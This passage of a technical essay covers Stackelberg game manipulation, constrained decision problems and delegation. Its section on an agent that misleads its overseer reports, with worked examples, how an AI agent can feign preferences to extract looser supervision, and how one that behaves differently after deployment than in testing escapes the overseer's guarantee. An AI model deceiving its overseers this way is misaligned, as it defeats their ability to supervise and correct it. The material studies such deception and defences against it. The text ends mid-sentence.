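Chen and colleagues characterise the inducible distributions by applying a test at the root and, where necessary, repeating it in the branches below. Let *p* be a realisable distribution and *u*ᴸ(*p*) the leader's expected payoff from it. For a node *v*, let *T*_v be the part of the tree from *v* onwards, *p*|_v the distribution of outcomes given that play reaches *v*, and *M*(*v*) the leader's maximin value in *T*_v.

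If the leader moves at the root, *p* is inducible if and only if all of the following hold:

- *u*ᴸ(*p*|_v) is the same for every option *v* to which *p* gives positive probability at the root;
- *u*ᴸ(*p*) ≥ *M*(root);
- *p*|_v is inducible in *T*_v for every such *v*.

If the follower moves at the root and *p* uses option *v*, then *p* is inducible if and only if at least one of the following holds:

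- *u*ᴸ(*p*) ≥ min *M*(*v*′), where *v*′ ranges over the follower's other options;
- *p*|_v is inducible in *T*_v.

When the tree is a single leaf, its only distribution is trivially inducible, and the recursion ends there.

The condition on equal payoffs rules out the mix of Stop and High, because if two branches gave the leader different payoffs, she would move all her weight to the better one. The condition on the follower's other options gives him the threat he needs. If his worst alternative for the leader guarantees her no more than *u*ᴸ(*p*), he can threaten to choose it to keep her at the target, even if she mixes between outcomes with very different payoffs for her. Without such an alternative, the distribution has to be inducible in the branch he chooses.

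To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Chen and colleagues again construct the payoffs. At a leader node, the follower reports the negatives of her payoffs in every branch that *p* doesn't use. At a follower node where a threat is available, let *k* be the alternative with the lowest maximin value and *m* that value. Let *K* be the leader's highest payoff anywhere in the tree plus 1, or 1 if that is larger. The follower's reported payoff for an outcome *z* is then:

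- −*u*ᴸ(*z*) if *z* is in the support of *p*;
- −*u*ᴸ(*z*) + *m* − *u*ᴸ(*p*) if *z* lies under the threat *k*;
- −2*K* otherwise.

Under *k*, the follower can hold the leader to *m*, so he can guarantee himself at least −*u*ᴸ(*p*) on his reported payoffs and won't stay for less. If her commitment leads only to outcomes in the support, his payoff is the negative of hers, so she gets at most *u*ᴸ(*p*) when he stays. If he carries out the threat, she gets at most *m*, which is no more than *u*ᴸ(*p*). Putting weight on outcomes outside the support doesn't help her, because they are so bad for him that she would have to give up more elsewhere to keep him from leaving.

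In the Stop/Quit game, suppose the target is an even mix of High and Low, which gives each player 3. The recipe gives the follower payoffs of −6 for High, 0 for Low, −3 for Quit and −14 for Middle. If the leader puts weight *h* on High and *m* on Middle, the follower stays only if 6*h* + 14*m* is at most 3. The leader's payoff is 6*h* + 3*m*, which is then at most 3 − 11*m*. So she can get at most 3 by continuing, and she gets it by putting weight 1/2 on High and none on Middle. Stopping also pays her 3, so the target is an equilibrium.

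### Why two outcomes are enough

The conditions allow distributions over many outcomes, but by Chen and colleagues' two-outcome theorem, some inducible distribution with at most two outcomes gives the follower at least as high a true payoff as any other. They call such a distribution "Y-shape" because the paths to two outcomes run together from the root and then fork. The fork is always at a leader node, since the follower doesn't randomise.

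The proof takes any inducible distribution and finds one with at most two outcomes that is at least as good for both players. It works by induction on the tree. The Stop/Quit game needs both of its main steps if the starting distribution is the following:

| Outcome | Probability | Leader's payoff | Follower's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| **High** | 1/8 | 6 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 1/4 | 3 | 1 |
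| **Low** | 1/8 | 0 | 6 |

The leader averages 3 and the follower 1.5. The distribution is inducible because stopping and continuing both give the leader 3 on average, that average equals her maximin value, and the follower can threaten to quit, which would give her only 2.

The root is a leader node, so the proof keeps the branch in use that is best for the follower. Stop gives him 1. If the leader continues, the probabilities become 1/4 for High, 1/2 for Middle and 1/4 for Low, which gives him 2. The proof therefore drops Stop and has her continue for certain. Her payoff stays at 3, because inducibility already required the two branches to give her the same payoff. The new distribution therefore still meets the maximin condition at the root.

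Three outcomes remain, and the next node is the follower's. We can plot each outcome as a point, with the leader's payoff on the horizontal axis and the follower's true payoff on the vertical axis. High is at (6, 0), Middle at (3, 1) and Low at (0, 6). Any mix of the three lies in the triangle with these corners, and the current mix is at (3, 2). Moving straight up from there raises the follower's payoff without changing the leader's, until we reach the side between High and Low at (3, 3). Every point on that side is a mix of just those two outcomes, and (3, 3) is the even mix. The leader still gets 3, so the threat to quit still works and the even mix is inducible. The follower's payoff has risen from 1.5 to 3.

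The same argument works with any number of outcomes. Their mixes fill a polygon, possibly a flattened one, and from any point in it we can move to an edge, which joins two outcomes, without hurting either player. The new mix is still realisable because it uses only outcomes from the old one. The leader's payoff is no lower, so a threat that deterred her before still does.

At some follower nodes, no threat is available, and the distribution is inducible only because it is inducible in the branch the follower chooses. For these nodes, the proof relies on having already found a suitable distribution in that smaller tree. The follower makes every alternative at the node unattractive, so the rest of the game reduces to that branch.

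In the example, the most the follower can get from any inducible distribution is 3, because the leader must get at least 3 and no outcome gives the two players more than 6 in total. The most he can get when the leader cannot randomise is 1. Chen and colleagues proved that the follower never does worse when the leader can randomise, because he can still induce every outcome he could before.

The theorem guarantees that some best inducible distribution has at most two outcomes, but other best ones may have more. Suppose Middle were worth 3 to the follower instead of 1. Then Middle for certain, the even mix of High and Low, and a mix that puts 1/3 on each of High, Middle and Low would all give each player 3. All three distributions would be inducible and best for him. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of outcomes in inducible distributions that aren't best, such as the four-outcome one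 above.

### Finding the best report

Because two outcomes are enough, the follower can find a best report by checking pairs. Chen and colleagues' algorithm goes through each option at each of his nodes, and each pair of outcomes below that option whose paths fork at a leader node. It calculates the least the leader must get, which is the larger of her highest maximin value at any node above the follower's node and the lowest maximin value among his alternatives. It then chooses the weights on the two outcomes that give him the most while meeting this minimum. It also checks single outcomes that need no threat.

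For High and Low in the example, stopping requires the leader to get at least 3, and the threat to quit requires at least 2. The minimum is therefore 3, so High needs a weight of at least 1/2. The follower prefers Low, so the algorithm gives High exactly 1/2.

If the tree has |*H*| decision nodes and |*Z*| outcomes, the running time is of order |*H*| × |*Z*|². Constructing the payoffs afterwards takes time of order |*H*| × |*Z*|. When the leader cannot randomise, the whole problem takes linear time, because the follower only needs to find his best outcome among those that give the leader at least her maximin value.

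Chen and colleagues published the work in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025. The pseudocode in the 2022 preprint appears to contain an error. It compares each new candidate with the best distribution so far by the leader's payoffs, although the aim is to maximise the follower's. On the Stop/Quit game, the printed version would return High with probability 1, which gives the follower 0 when he could get 3. Comparing the follower's true payoffs fixes this.

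The preprint also gives a shortcut for testing distributions with one or two outcomes without recursion, but the version for single outcomes is too strict. It requires the outcome to give the leader at least her maximin value at each of her nodes on the path. This would exclude Middle, because she can get 6 at her last node. But Middle meets the full conditions, and the follower can induce it by threatening to quit. The algorithm doesn't miss such cases, because one outcome in a pair can have all the weight.

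### Making the outcome unique

The even mix of High and Low is an equilibrium, but the leader would also get 3 by stopping, which would leave the follower with 1. To rule this out, the follower needs a strongly inducible target, one that he can make the only equilibrium result.

For distributions with at most two outcomes, Chen and colleagues found exact conditions, which are mostly strict versions of the earlier ones. If the leader moves at the root, the distribution must use only one of her options. Otherwise the branches she mixes would give her the same utility, and she could put all her probability on either. The distribution must also give her strictly more than the maximin value of every option she passes up, and it must be strongly inducible in the branch she takes. If the follower moves at the root, he needs either a threat that guarantees she gets strictly less than the target gives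 her or a distribution that is strongly inducible in the branch he chooses. If there are two outcomes, they must also give her different utilities.

In the Stop/Quit game, the follower can meet these conditions by aiming for slightly more weight on High. With 0.51 on High and 0.49 on Low, the leader gets 3.06 and the follower gets 2.94. The follower lowers his reported payoff for Quit from −3 to −3.06 and leaves his other reported payoffs unchanged. The leader now strictly prefers continuing to stopping, and the follower will accept at most 0.51 on High, so the equilibrium result is unique.

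With 0.501 on High he would get 2.994, and he can get as close to 3 as he likes. But at exactly 3 the leader is again indifferent between stopping and continuing. This game therefore has no best strongly inducible distribution, because for each one there is another that gives him a slightly higher payoff. Chen and colleagues give a game of the same kind in which the best inducible payoff is 1.5. The follower can strongly induce payoffs as close to 1.5 as he likes, but if he tries to induce exactly 1.5, the leader may choose another equilibrium in which the follower's payoff is arbitrarily low.

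Requiring uniqueness sometimes lowers the follower's payoff much more. Suppose the leader can stop, which gives her 2 and the follower −10, or continue. If she continues, the follower chooses between an outcome that gives her 2 and him 5 and one that gives each of them 0. He can induce the outcome that gives him 5, but not uniquely, because she is then indifferent between continuing and stopping, and he has nothing better to offer her. The only result he can make unique is the one in which she stops, which he would do by reporting that he prefers the outcome that gives her 0. He would then get −10. In some games, no distribution is strongly inducible, for instance if the leader has a choice at the root and every outcome gives her the same payoff.

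Chen and colleagues also determined exactly when the follower can insist on uniqueness and lose at most an arbitrarily small amount. This is possible in three cases. In the first, some best inducible distribution has two outcomes with different payoffs for the leader, so the follower can shift a little weight towards the one she prefers, as with High and Low. In the second, some best inducible distribution is already strongly inducible. In the third, some best inducible distribution has an outcome in its support that meets two conditions. At some node above that outcome, the follower has an alternative that guarantees the leader no more than the outcome gives her, and below the same node, the leader can mix in another outcome that gives her more. Adding a little of this better outcome gives her a reason to choose the target, and the follower's threat to use the alternative stops her from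 adding too much.

The two-outcome result also holds for strong inducibility. For any strongly inducible distribution, there is one with at most two outcomes that is also strongly inducible and at least as good for both players. The follower can find out in polynomial time whether any strongly inducible distribution exists and whether there is a best one. If there is no best one, he can find one whose payoff is as close as he likes to the upper limit.

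All these results assume that the players see every earlier move. When some moves are hidden, even computing the leader's best commitment is NP-hard, and Chen and colleagues left the follower's manipulation problem in that setting for future work. They also note that if the leader could misreport her payoffs too, it would be a Nash equilibrium for her to report truthfully while the follower makes whatever report is best for him. Neither player could then gain by changing only their own report. They did not work out this game's other equilibria, which they suggest might point to a better defence for the leader.

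## When one outcome is enough and when more than two are needed

The follower's best target needs at most two outcomes in both one-shot games and game trees. In one-shot games, this follows from a general rule about averages that applies to anyone choosing probabilities, including an overseer with no opponent. Under other aims and constraints, the same rule can give a target with one outcome, or with three or more.

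### Counting constraints

Suppose someone chooses probabilities for *n* outcomes to maximise an average, such as the expected value of the outcome, while keeping within limits on other averages, such as the expected risk. The aim and the constraints are then linear. If a best solution exists, some best solution gives positive probability to no more outcomes than there are binding constraints, which are the constraints it meets with nothing to spare. The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 counts as one of these constraints.

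To see why, take a best solution that uses more outcomes than it has binding constraints, and consider small shifts of probability among those outcomes. To keep the binding constraints at their limits, a shift must satisfy one equation per constraint. There are more outcomes than equations, so some non-zero shift satisfies them all, and so does its reverse. Neither shift can improve the aim, because the solution was already best, and neither can worsen it, because the other would then improve it. We can therefore keep shifting in one direction at no loss until an outcome's probability reaches zero or another constraint binds. Either event narrows the gap between the number of outcomes in use and the number of binding constraints, and repeating the process closes it.

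The follower's linear programme in a one-shot game has this form. The leader's maximin value and the sum of the probabilities make two constraints, so two of her rows are enough. His best target in the a/b/c game uses two. In the U/D game his best target gives the leader more than her maximin value, so that constraint doesn't bind, and a single outcome, (D, R), is enough. (The rule doesn't cover game trees, for which Chen and colleagues needed a separate proof.)

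### An example with three outcomes

An overseer might have to choose among a fast but risky way of doing a task, a safe but expensive way, and not doing it at all:

| | Value | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (fast) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **B** (safe) | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **C** (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no limits on risk or cost, the best choice is A every time, worth 10.

Now suppose the expected risk cannot exceed 2. A can then have a probability of at most 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 should go to B. This mix has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4. If the expected cost also cannot exceed 5, B can have a probability of at most 0.5. The remaining 0.3 has to go to C, and the expected value falls to 6.

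The third outcome adds a lot of value here. If the overseer could use only two outcomes, the best mix within both limits would be half B and half C, worth 4. If she could use only one, it would have to be C, worth 0. With the risk limit alone, using one outcome instead of a mix loses much less value, because B every time is worth 8.

An extra limit doesn't always add an outcome. A cost limit of 9 would change nothing, because the mix of A and B costs only 8 on average. Nor would a rule that A may happen at most 20% of the time, because it is equivalent to the risk limit. Only limits on averages create a reason to mix. If the overseer instead required every single outcome to have a risk of at most 2, she would have to rule out A, and with no cost limit, B every time would then be best.

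### Aims that are not averages

An overseer who cares about variety doesn't have a linear aim. Suppose she measures variety by the probability that two independent runs end differently, and adds 10 times this probability to the expected value. With no limits on risk or cost, her best distribution is about 53% A, 43% B and 3% C. She includes C, which has no value in itself, because even a small chance of it makes the results more varied. With more outcomes and a large enough weight on variety, the best distribution would give every outcome some probability.

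A designer may also need more than two outcomes to match a given distribution. For example, a tutoring program might have to give hints, worked examples and full answers in fixed proportions. If she penalises every departure from those proportions, the best solution is to match them exactly. A penalty for departing from a model's starting behaviour is also nonlinear, and it can keep many outcomes in use even when the reward takes only two values.

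Some nonlinear aims and constraints still need only a small number of outcomes. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, maximised an average reward while limiting its variance, and found that a mix of at most two pure policies is optimal. We can see why in a one-shot version, using the fact that variance is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward. If we hold the average reward fixed at its value in the best solution, minimising the average squared reward is a linear problem with two constraints, so two outcomes can achieve the same average reward with no more variance. More generally, if an aim depends on the probabilities only through *d* averages, then *d* + 1 outcomes are enough, because we can hold those averages fixed as constraints. Variety has no small bound of this kind because it depends on every probability separately.

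### When chance also affects the result

So far, whoever chose the probabilities could pick any mix of outcomes directly. If chance also plays a part, even a fixed strategy can lead to many outcomes, so the rule limits the number of strategies in the mix, not the number of outcomes.

The standard model is a constrained Markov decision process. An agent repeatedly observes a state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent maximises the average of one quantity while keeping the averages of others within limits. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state.

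The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with a left and a right state, in which only the first step counts. On the right, the agent can only stay, which scores 1 on both a main measure and a second measure. On the left, it can stay and score 0 on both, or move right and score 1 on the main measure and −1 on the second. Its average on the second measure must be at least 0. The agent starts on the left with probability 3/4 and otherwise on the right. Always moving gives an average of −1/2 on the second measure, which breaks the limit. Never moving meets the limit but averages only 1/4 on the main measure. If the agent moves with probability 1/3 when it starts on the left, it meets the limit exactly and averages 1/2 on the main measure. This policy mixes two deterministic policies but has three possible results: staying on the left, moving right, and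 starting on the right.

*Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) proves that, in a process that runs indefinitely, an agent with one limit on its average cost never needs more than two deterministic policies. The proof assumes a finite number of states, one of which the agent can reach from every other state under any deterministic policy. The method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and finds the best policy for each value of λ. As λ increases, the average cost of the best policy never rises. If one of these policies has exactly the permitted average cost, it is optimal by itself. Otherwise, at some critical value of λ, two policies are equally good, one with an average cost above the limit and the other below it. The agent tosses a biased coin at every step to decide which of the two to follow. The average cost changes continuously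 with the coin's bias, so some bias meets the limit exactly.

In the A/B/C example with only the risk limit, the critical λ is 0.2, which makes A worth 10 − 2 = 8, the same as B. The coin's bias equals the share of A in this example because no choice affects later ones. In a longer process, each choice affects later states, and Beutler and Ross warn against assuming that a coin with bias *q* produces long-run averages in the proportions *q* and 1 − *q*.

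They later showed that the agent needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this to *K* limits, where the agent needs to randomise in at most *K* states. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, found that the agent needs to mix at most *J* + 1 deterministic policies to meet *J* limits, even in some models with infinitely many states.

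A limit on a sum of quantities does not raise the maximum number of deterministic components needed if each quantity is already limited individually. In *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, Sun and Pappas (2026) schedule *K* sensors that share one channel, with a limit on how often each sensor may transmit and another on how often they may transmit in total. Only one sensor can transmit at a time, so the total frequency is the sum of the individual ones. The *K* + 1 limits therefore count as *K*, and the best schedule needs at most *K* + 1 deterministic components instead of *K* + 2.

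### A reward that only creates a tie

Training the agent to maximise a single reward built from the critical λ does not guarantee the mix the overseer wants. Under the reward "value minus 0.2 times risk", A and B are both worth 8, and so is every mix of them. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly could choose A every time, with an expected risk of 10 when the limit is 2. With both limits in force, the corresponding reward is value minus risk minus 0.8 times cost. A, B and C are then all worth 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer the intended three-way mix to any other mix of them.

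*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this problem to question whether a single reward function is enough for every task. It suggests that the weight on the constraint should keep adjusting as the policy changes. The penalty for risk rises when the agent drifts towards A, making A less attractive, and falls when the agent drifts towards B. The overseer then has to run a procedure that keeps responding to the agent, rather than write down a reward once.

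A follower who sets his own payoffs is usually indifferent between two of his own responses at his target, but how he breaks the tie doesn't affect the mix because the leader has committed to the probabilities.

### The same count for signals

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits to a rule for releasing information, and a receiver updates her beliefs and acts. Each signal leads her to a particular belief, so the sender is in effect choosing a distribution over beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that the only restriction Bayes's law places on this distribution is that the beliefs must average to what she believed at the start. With *N* possible states of the world, this is *N* − 1 separate equations. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 brings the total to *N* constraints, so *N* signals are enough.

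*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2017) gives an example in which a firm wants investors to approve its projects. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they believe it has at least a 7/8 chance of being good. The firm does best to send a favourable message for every good project and for one in seven bad projects, and investors then approve 4/7 of all projects. The firm needs two signals in this example, which has two states, good and bad.

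Le Treust and Tomala then limit how much information the firm can send. This is a limit on an average, so it raises the bound from two signals to three. The extra signal isn't always useful. When the firm can send only one two-valued message for every two projects, the best approval rate is about 52%, and two beliefs are still enough to reach it. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Constrained Information Design*, extend the bound to *N* + *K* signals for *K* such limits, and show that limits met with room to spare don't count toward *K*. They also explain why folding a limit into the sender's aim doesn't show that *N* signals are still enough. The right weight on the limit is itself part of the solution, and the resulting problem can have best solutions that break the limit, as A does in the example above.

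*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020) shows that the bound stays at *N* no matter how many limits there are, if each limit must hold for every signal separately. Such limits are like the rule that no single outcome may have a risk above 2.

The number of signals needed also depends on the receiver's preferences. If she maximises expected utility, the sender needs only one signal for each action he wants her to take. He can merge two signals that lead to the same action, because an action that is best for her under the beliefs that both signals produce is also best under the average of those beliefs. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) shows that merging can fail when the receiver's preferences aren't linear in her beliefs. The sender may then need as many signals for a single action as there are states.

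### The same count for payments

Contracts have a similar bound, but it limits the number of outcomes that earn a payment. A principal wants an agent to take a certain action at the lowest expected payment, and payments can't be negative. If the agent has *n* actions, there are *n* − 1 constraints, each making the desired action at least as good for the agent as one of the others. The payments don't have to sum to a fixed total, which would add another constraint. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) concludes that some optimal contract pays for at most *n* − 1 outcomes.

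In Dütting and colleagues' example, the agent has three actions, so a contract might have to pay for as many as two results. The optimal contract pays only for the result worth 7, because the only binding constraint is the one that stops the agent from switching to the less demanding action. The principal pays for that result because it best distinguishes the two actions. It is 5/3 times as likely under the demanding action as under the other, whereas the result worth 1 is only a third as likely. Both results still occur, since that depends on the agent's action and the limit of two applies only to how many results the principal pays for.

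### Whether a mix is required, and whether anyone wants it

Two outcomes are enough, but sometimes one will do. If we add an outcome D to the A/B/C example, with value 8.4, risk 2 and no cost, and keep only the risk limit, then choosing D every time is as good as the mix of A and B. If D had value 9, the overseer would have no reason to mix outcomes.

Randomness in the environment can also replace randomness in the agent's policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) identifies a class of processes in which deterministic policies are optimal despite the constraints. In these processes, the next state is drawn at random from a continuum, and no single state has positive probability. An agent can then get the effect of randomising by acting differently in different parts of the continuum.

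A fixed rotation can also replace random choice. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that it can do as well when there is a single limit on a long-run average. The overseer in the example could use A on every fifth run and B on the others. A leader can't use a rotation if the follower can work it out, because he would then know her next action.

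Even where a mix is strictly better, the overseer may not want one. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes, it is hard to justify a website or a self-driving car that decides what to do at random. Pseudorandom numbers make the behaviour reproducible, but they don't explain why one customer got a different result from another. In the example with only the risk limit, an overseer who insists on a single outcome gives up 0.4 of 8.4, which may be acceptable. With both limits, she gives up everything. In larger problems, even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

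Solutions with few outcomes can also be fragile. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors in the principal's estimates, and that they sometimes pay less for a better result. In their example, giving the agent half of whatever he produces leaves the principal with 3 instead of 3.5. The mix of A and B also depends on accurate estimates. If A's true risk were 12 instead of 10, the expected risk would be 2.4, and the overseer would exceed her limit without knowing it.

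## Whether the overseer is the leader, the payoff-setter or both

The rule about counting constraints applies to anyone who chooses probabilities, with or without an opponent. The theorem of Chen and colleagues needs a leader with actions and payoffs of her own, who commits after someone else has fixed the payoffs the follower acts on. An overseer who wants to use it must first work out who that leader is. There are three possibilities:

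| Leader | Follower | Payoff-setter | Main limit on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | AI agent | AI agent | What the overseer can guarantee herself |
| An outsider | AI agent | Overseer | What the outsider can guarantee herself |
| Overseer | AI agent | Overseer | What it costs to change the agent's payoffs |

### An agent that misleads its overseer

On the most literal reading, the theorem describes an AI agent's power over its overseer. The agent acts as if it had preferences other than its own. The overseer studies this behaviour and commits to the policy that would be best if those preferences were real.

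That power can be large. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* gives a game with two types of follower, A and B, which are equally likely. If we call the leader's two actions strict and loose supervision, her payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **strict** | 1 | 0 |
| **loose** | 0 | ε |

Type A always prefers response 2, type B always prefers response 1, and both prefer loose supervision. An overseer who trusts what she sees supervises type A loosely, which gives her ε, and type B strictly, which gives her 1. But type B gets only 0.2 under strict supervision. If it gives response 2 instead, it looks like type A, so she supervises it loosely. It then gets 0.8, and she gets ε from both types. Supervising everyone strictly would have given her an average of 0.5, which exceeds ε by a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks.

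A false appearance can also help the overseer. The same paper uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. The follower always does better by defecting, so a leader who knows this defects too, and both get −2. Suppose he instead appears to value mutual cooperation at 0, which is what he gets by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperating is then a best response if she is certain to cooperate, and only then. She cooperates, and both get −1. (The paper uses an apparent value of 1, which works if the leader has to commit to a single action. A leader who can randomise would respond to that value by cooperating only half the time, and the follower's true payoff would stay at −2.)

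The follower in these examples keeps acting on the false payoffs after the leader has committed. If he stopped pretending in the prisoner's dilemma, he would defect against a leader committed to cooperating and leave her with −3, when she could have guaranteed herself −2 by defecting. So the overseer is guaranteed her maximin value only if the agent keeps behaving as it did while she was learning about it. An agent that behaves differently after deployment than in testing doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises, and it can leave her with less than that value.

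### When the agent does not know what the overseer wants

A follower who wants to manipulate a leader has to know which outcomes she prefers. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation* assumes he already knows this. The method in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* lets him learn it by observing what she commits to in response to different reports.

In the U/D game, for example, the follower first reports that L is strictly best for him whatever the leader does. She commits to U, so he learns that she prefers U to D when he plays L. He then makes the false report described earlier, under which R is a best response only if she commits to D outright. She can now get either her best outcome in column L or (D, R). She commits to D, so he learns that she prefers (D, R) to anything in column L. In this small game, the second report is also his best manipulation.

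Larger games take more work because the follower needs to know how the leader values mixed commitments. For a given response, he adjusts his report until several different commitments are all equilibria. They must then be worth the same to her, so they lie on a flat surface along which her payoff from that response is constant. From this surface, he can work out in which direction her payoff rises. He then looks for equally good commitments paired with different responses to compare her payoffs across responses. Not knowing the other player's payoffs is a bigger obstacle for the leader, who can need exponentially many queries in the worst case to learn the follower's best responses, whereas the follower needs only polynomially many reports.

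In a later version of the work, *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, Chen, Deng and the same two colleagues showed how to construct a payoff function with exactly the same inducible profiles as the leader's own. The follower still doesn't know the leader's exact payoffs, but he doesn't need them. They also extended the method to cases where the follower sees only the equilibrium the leader chooses, which the earlier paper had left open. A regulator could use the same technique to find out what an online platform is really maximising.

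The leader must still treat each report as coming from a new follower. This is much less realistic for an overseer who tests successive versions of one agent and keeps records than it is for an online platform. When many separate customers supervise an agent, the situation is closer to the platform's, although the agent's copies would have to pool what they learned.

### What the overseer can do about it

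Like the defender in the security example, a suspicious overseer can commit in advance to a menu that assigns a strategy to each type the agent might appear to be. In the supervision game, the menu assigns "strict" to both types, so type B gains nothing by imitating type A.

A menu can also do better than any single strategy. In another example from *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, a ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher enters one of them. A successful raid on area 1 is worth either 3 or 1 to the poacher, with equal probability, depending on black-market prices. If the ranger takes the poacher's behaviour at face value, the high-value poacher imitates the low-value one, and the ranger's average payoff is 0. The best single patrol plan for both types also gives her 0. With a menu, she can shift her patrol slightly, as in the security example, whenever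 the poacher appears to have the low value. This lowers her payoff by 0.005 if his value is low, but the high-value poacher no longer gains by pretending, so she averages 0.2475.

Finding the best menu is NP-hard, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a menu within a useful factor of the best one. The problem is easier when the agent has only a few possible types, and an overseer who knows how developers trained the agent might be able to establish that it does. If the menu may assign each apparent type a lottery over strategies, and the overseer requires that every type does best by being honest, she can compute the best such menu in polynomial time.

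A leader can also benefit from being more patient than the follower. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes work by Haghtalab and colleagues in which a leader who doesn't discount the future gets truthful responses from a follower who does.

In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues describe for when both players can misreport their payoffs, the leader, here the overseer, is honest. Once the follower's report is fixed, her best commitment against it is the one that is optimal for her true payoffs, so she gains nothing by pretending to have others. A menu, by contrast, works because she commits to it before the follower decides which payoffs to pretend to have.

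### An agent built to face someone else

The overseer may also build an agent to deal with an outsider. The overseer is then the payoff-setter, the agent is the follower and the outsider is the leader. The theorem applies directly, with the overseer's payoff in place of the follower's true payoff. This requires no deception, because the agent acts on the payoffs the overseer gave it, so the outsider is right to base a commitment on them.

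Suppose a supplier can post a price of 3 or 8 for a part that costs her 1 to make and that a company values at 10. If the company's purchasing agent also values the part at 10, it accepts either price, so she posts 8 and earns 7, and the company gains 2. If the company instead builds an agent that values the part at 5, the agent refuses to pay 8, so she posts 3 and earns 2, and the company gains 7. She still earns more than her maximin value, which is 0 because an agent could refuse every offer.

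Economists studied this use of agents long before AI agents could do the buying. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) let each player in a game hire an agent under a contract that everyone can see. They proved that any Pareto-optimal outcome, where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan remains optimal at each later stage. In the purchasing example, only one side has an agent, which it uses to get the outcome it likes best. If the supplier also used an agent with constructed payoffs, the two-outcome theorem would no longer cover the game.

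The supplier must be able to see how the company has set up its agent. If she can't, the agent's settings have no effect on the price she posts, and the company does best with an agent that accepts any price below 10. She can work this out, so she has no reason to expect a tougher agent and posts 8. Later research found that delegation generally loses most, though not always all, of its strategic effect when the contract is hidden.

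The company must also be unable to change the agent secretly. If the supplier posts 8 anyway, the company gains 2 by buying the part and nothing if its agent refuses, so a supplier who expects the company to override its agent posts 8. Open renegotiation is less damaging. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts before the final versions become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, but many more equilibria become possible, including one that maximises the firms' joint profit.

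These conditions may be hard for AI agents to meet. A company can change an agent's instructions in seconds, and a supplier can't read a payoff function from a model's weights. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) mentions two other ways for players to learn how an opponent will behave: committing to programs that can inspect each other's code, and simulating the opponent. A supplier could simulate the purchasing agent by testing a copy, but she would still need assurance that the company will use the same version in the real negotiation.

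The agent must also stick to the payoffs it was given. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) drops the usual assumption that an agent is loyal to its principal and studies whether the principal has an incentive to tell it the truth. In the purchasing example, the company gains by giving its agent a false valuation. If the agent learned the true valuation and tried to serve the company's real interests, it would accept 8, which would undo the commitment and leave the company 5 worse off.

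Some evidence suggests that delegation changes what people do. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through programmed agents than in person. Its explanation is that programming an agent in advance stops people from changing course in the heat of the game. It also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or more willing to cheat. These experiments concern how people restrain themselves, so they don't test whether an opponent adapts to the agent's payoffs, which the theorem requires.

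### An overseer who commits and sets the payoffs

An overseer who is both leader and payoff-setter has no other leader to satisfy, so the outcome no longer has to give the leader at least her maximin payoff. With a separate leader, no follower payoffs could produce (D, L) in the U/D game, because the leader would rather commit to U. An overseer with both roles can make L the agent's best response and play D herself, though she has no obvious reason to want this outcome. If she wants the highest expected payoff and can change the agent's payoffs without lowering her own payoff, she can pick her favourite outcome and doesn't need a distribution over several.

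Changing an agent's behaviour has drawbacks in practice. Wang and colleagues cap the reward because large rewards can push a language model far from its starting behaviour, and the model may then score highly while giving poor answers. If the agent has its own payoffs, which the overseer cannot rewrite, she may have to pay the agent to change its behaviour.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which the leader benefits from being able to pay the follower as well as commit to a strategy. Top gives her −1 whatever he does. Bottom gives her 2 if he plays Left and 0 otherwise. The follower's own payoffs are:

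| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The leader wants (Bottom, Left), which would give her 2 if she could rewrite the follower's payoffs for free. Without payments, the most she can get is 0, because Left is never better for the follower than Right. If she commits to Bottom and pays for Left, she has to pay 2 to match what he gets from Middle, which also leaves her with 0. She does better by combining a payment with a mixed commitment. She plays Top with probability 1/3, which makes Middle less attractive, and promises to pay 1 if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). All three responses are then worth 2/3 to the follower, and he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Left, which gives her an expected payoff of 1/3.

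To find her best commitment, she solves one linear programme for each response *j* that she might want from the follower. Let *x* be her mixed strategy and *e* ≥ 0 the expected payment. The programme is to

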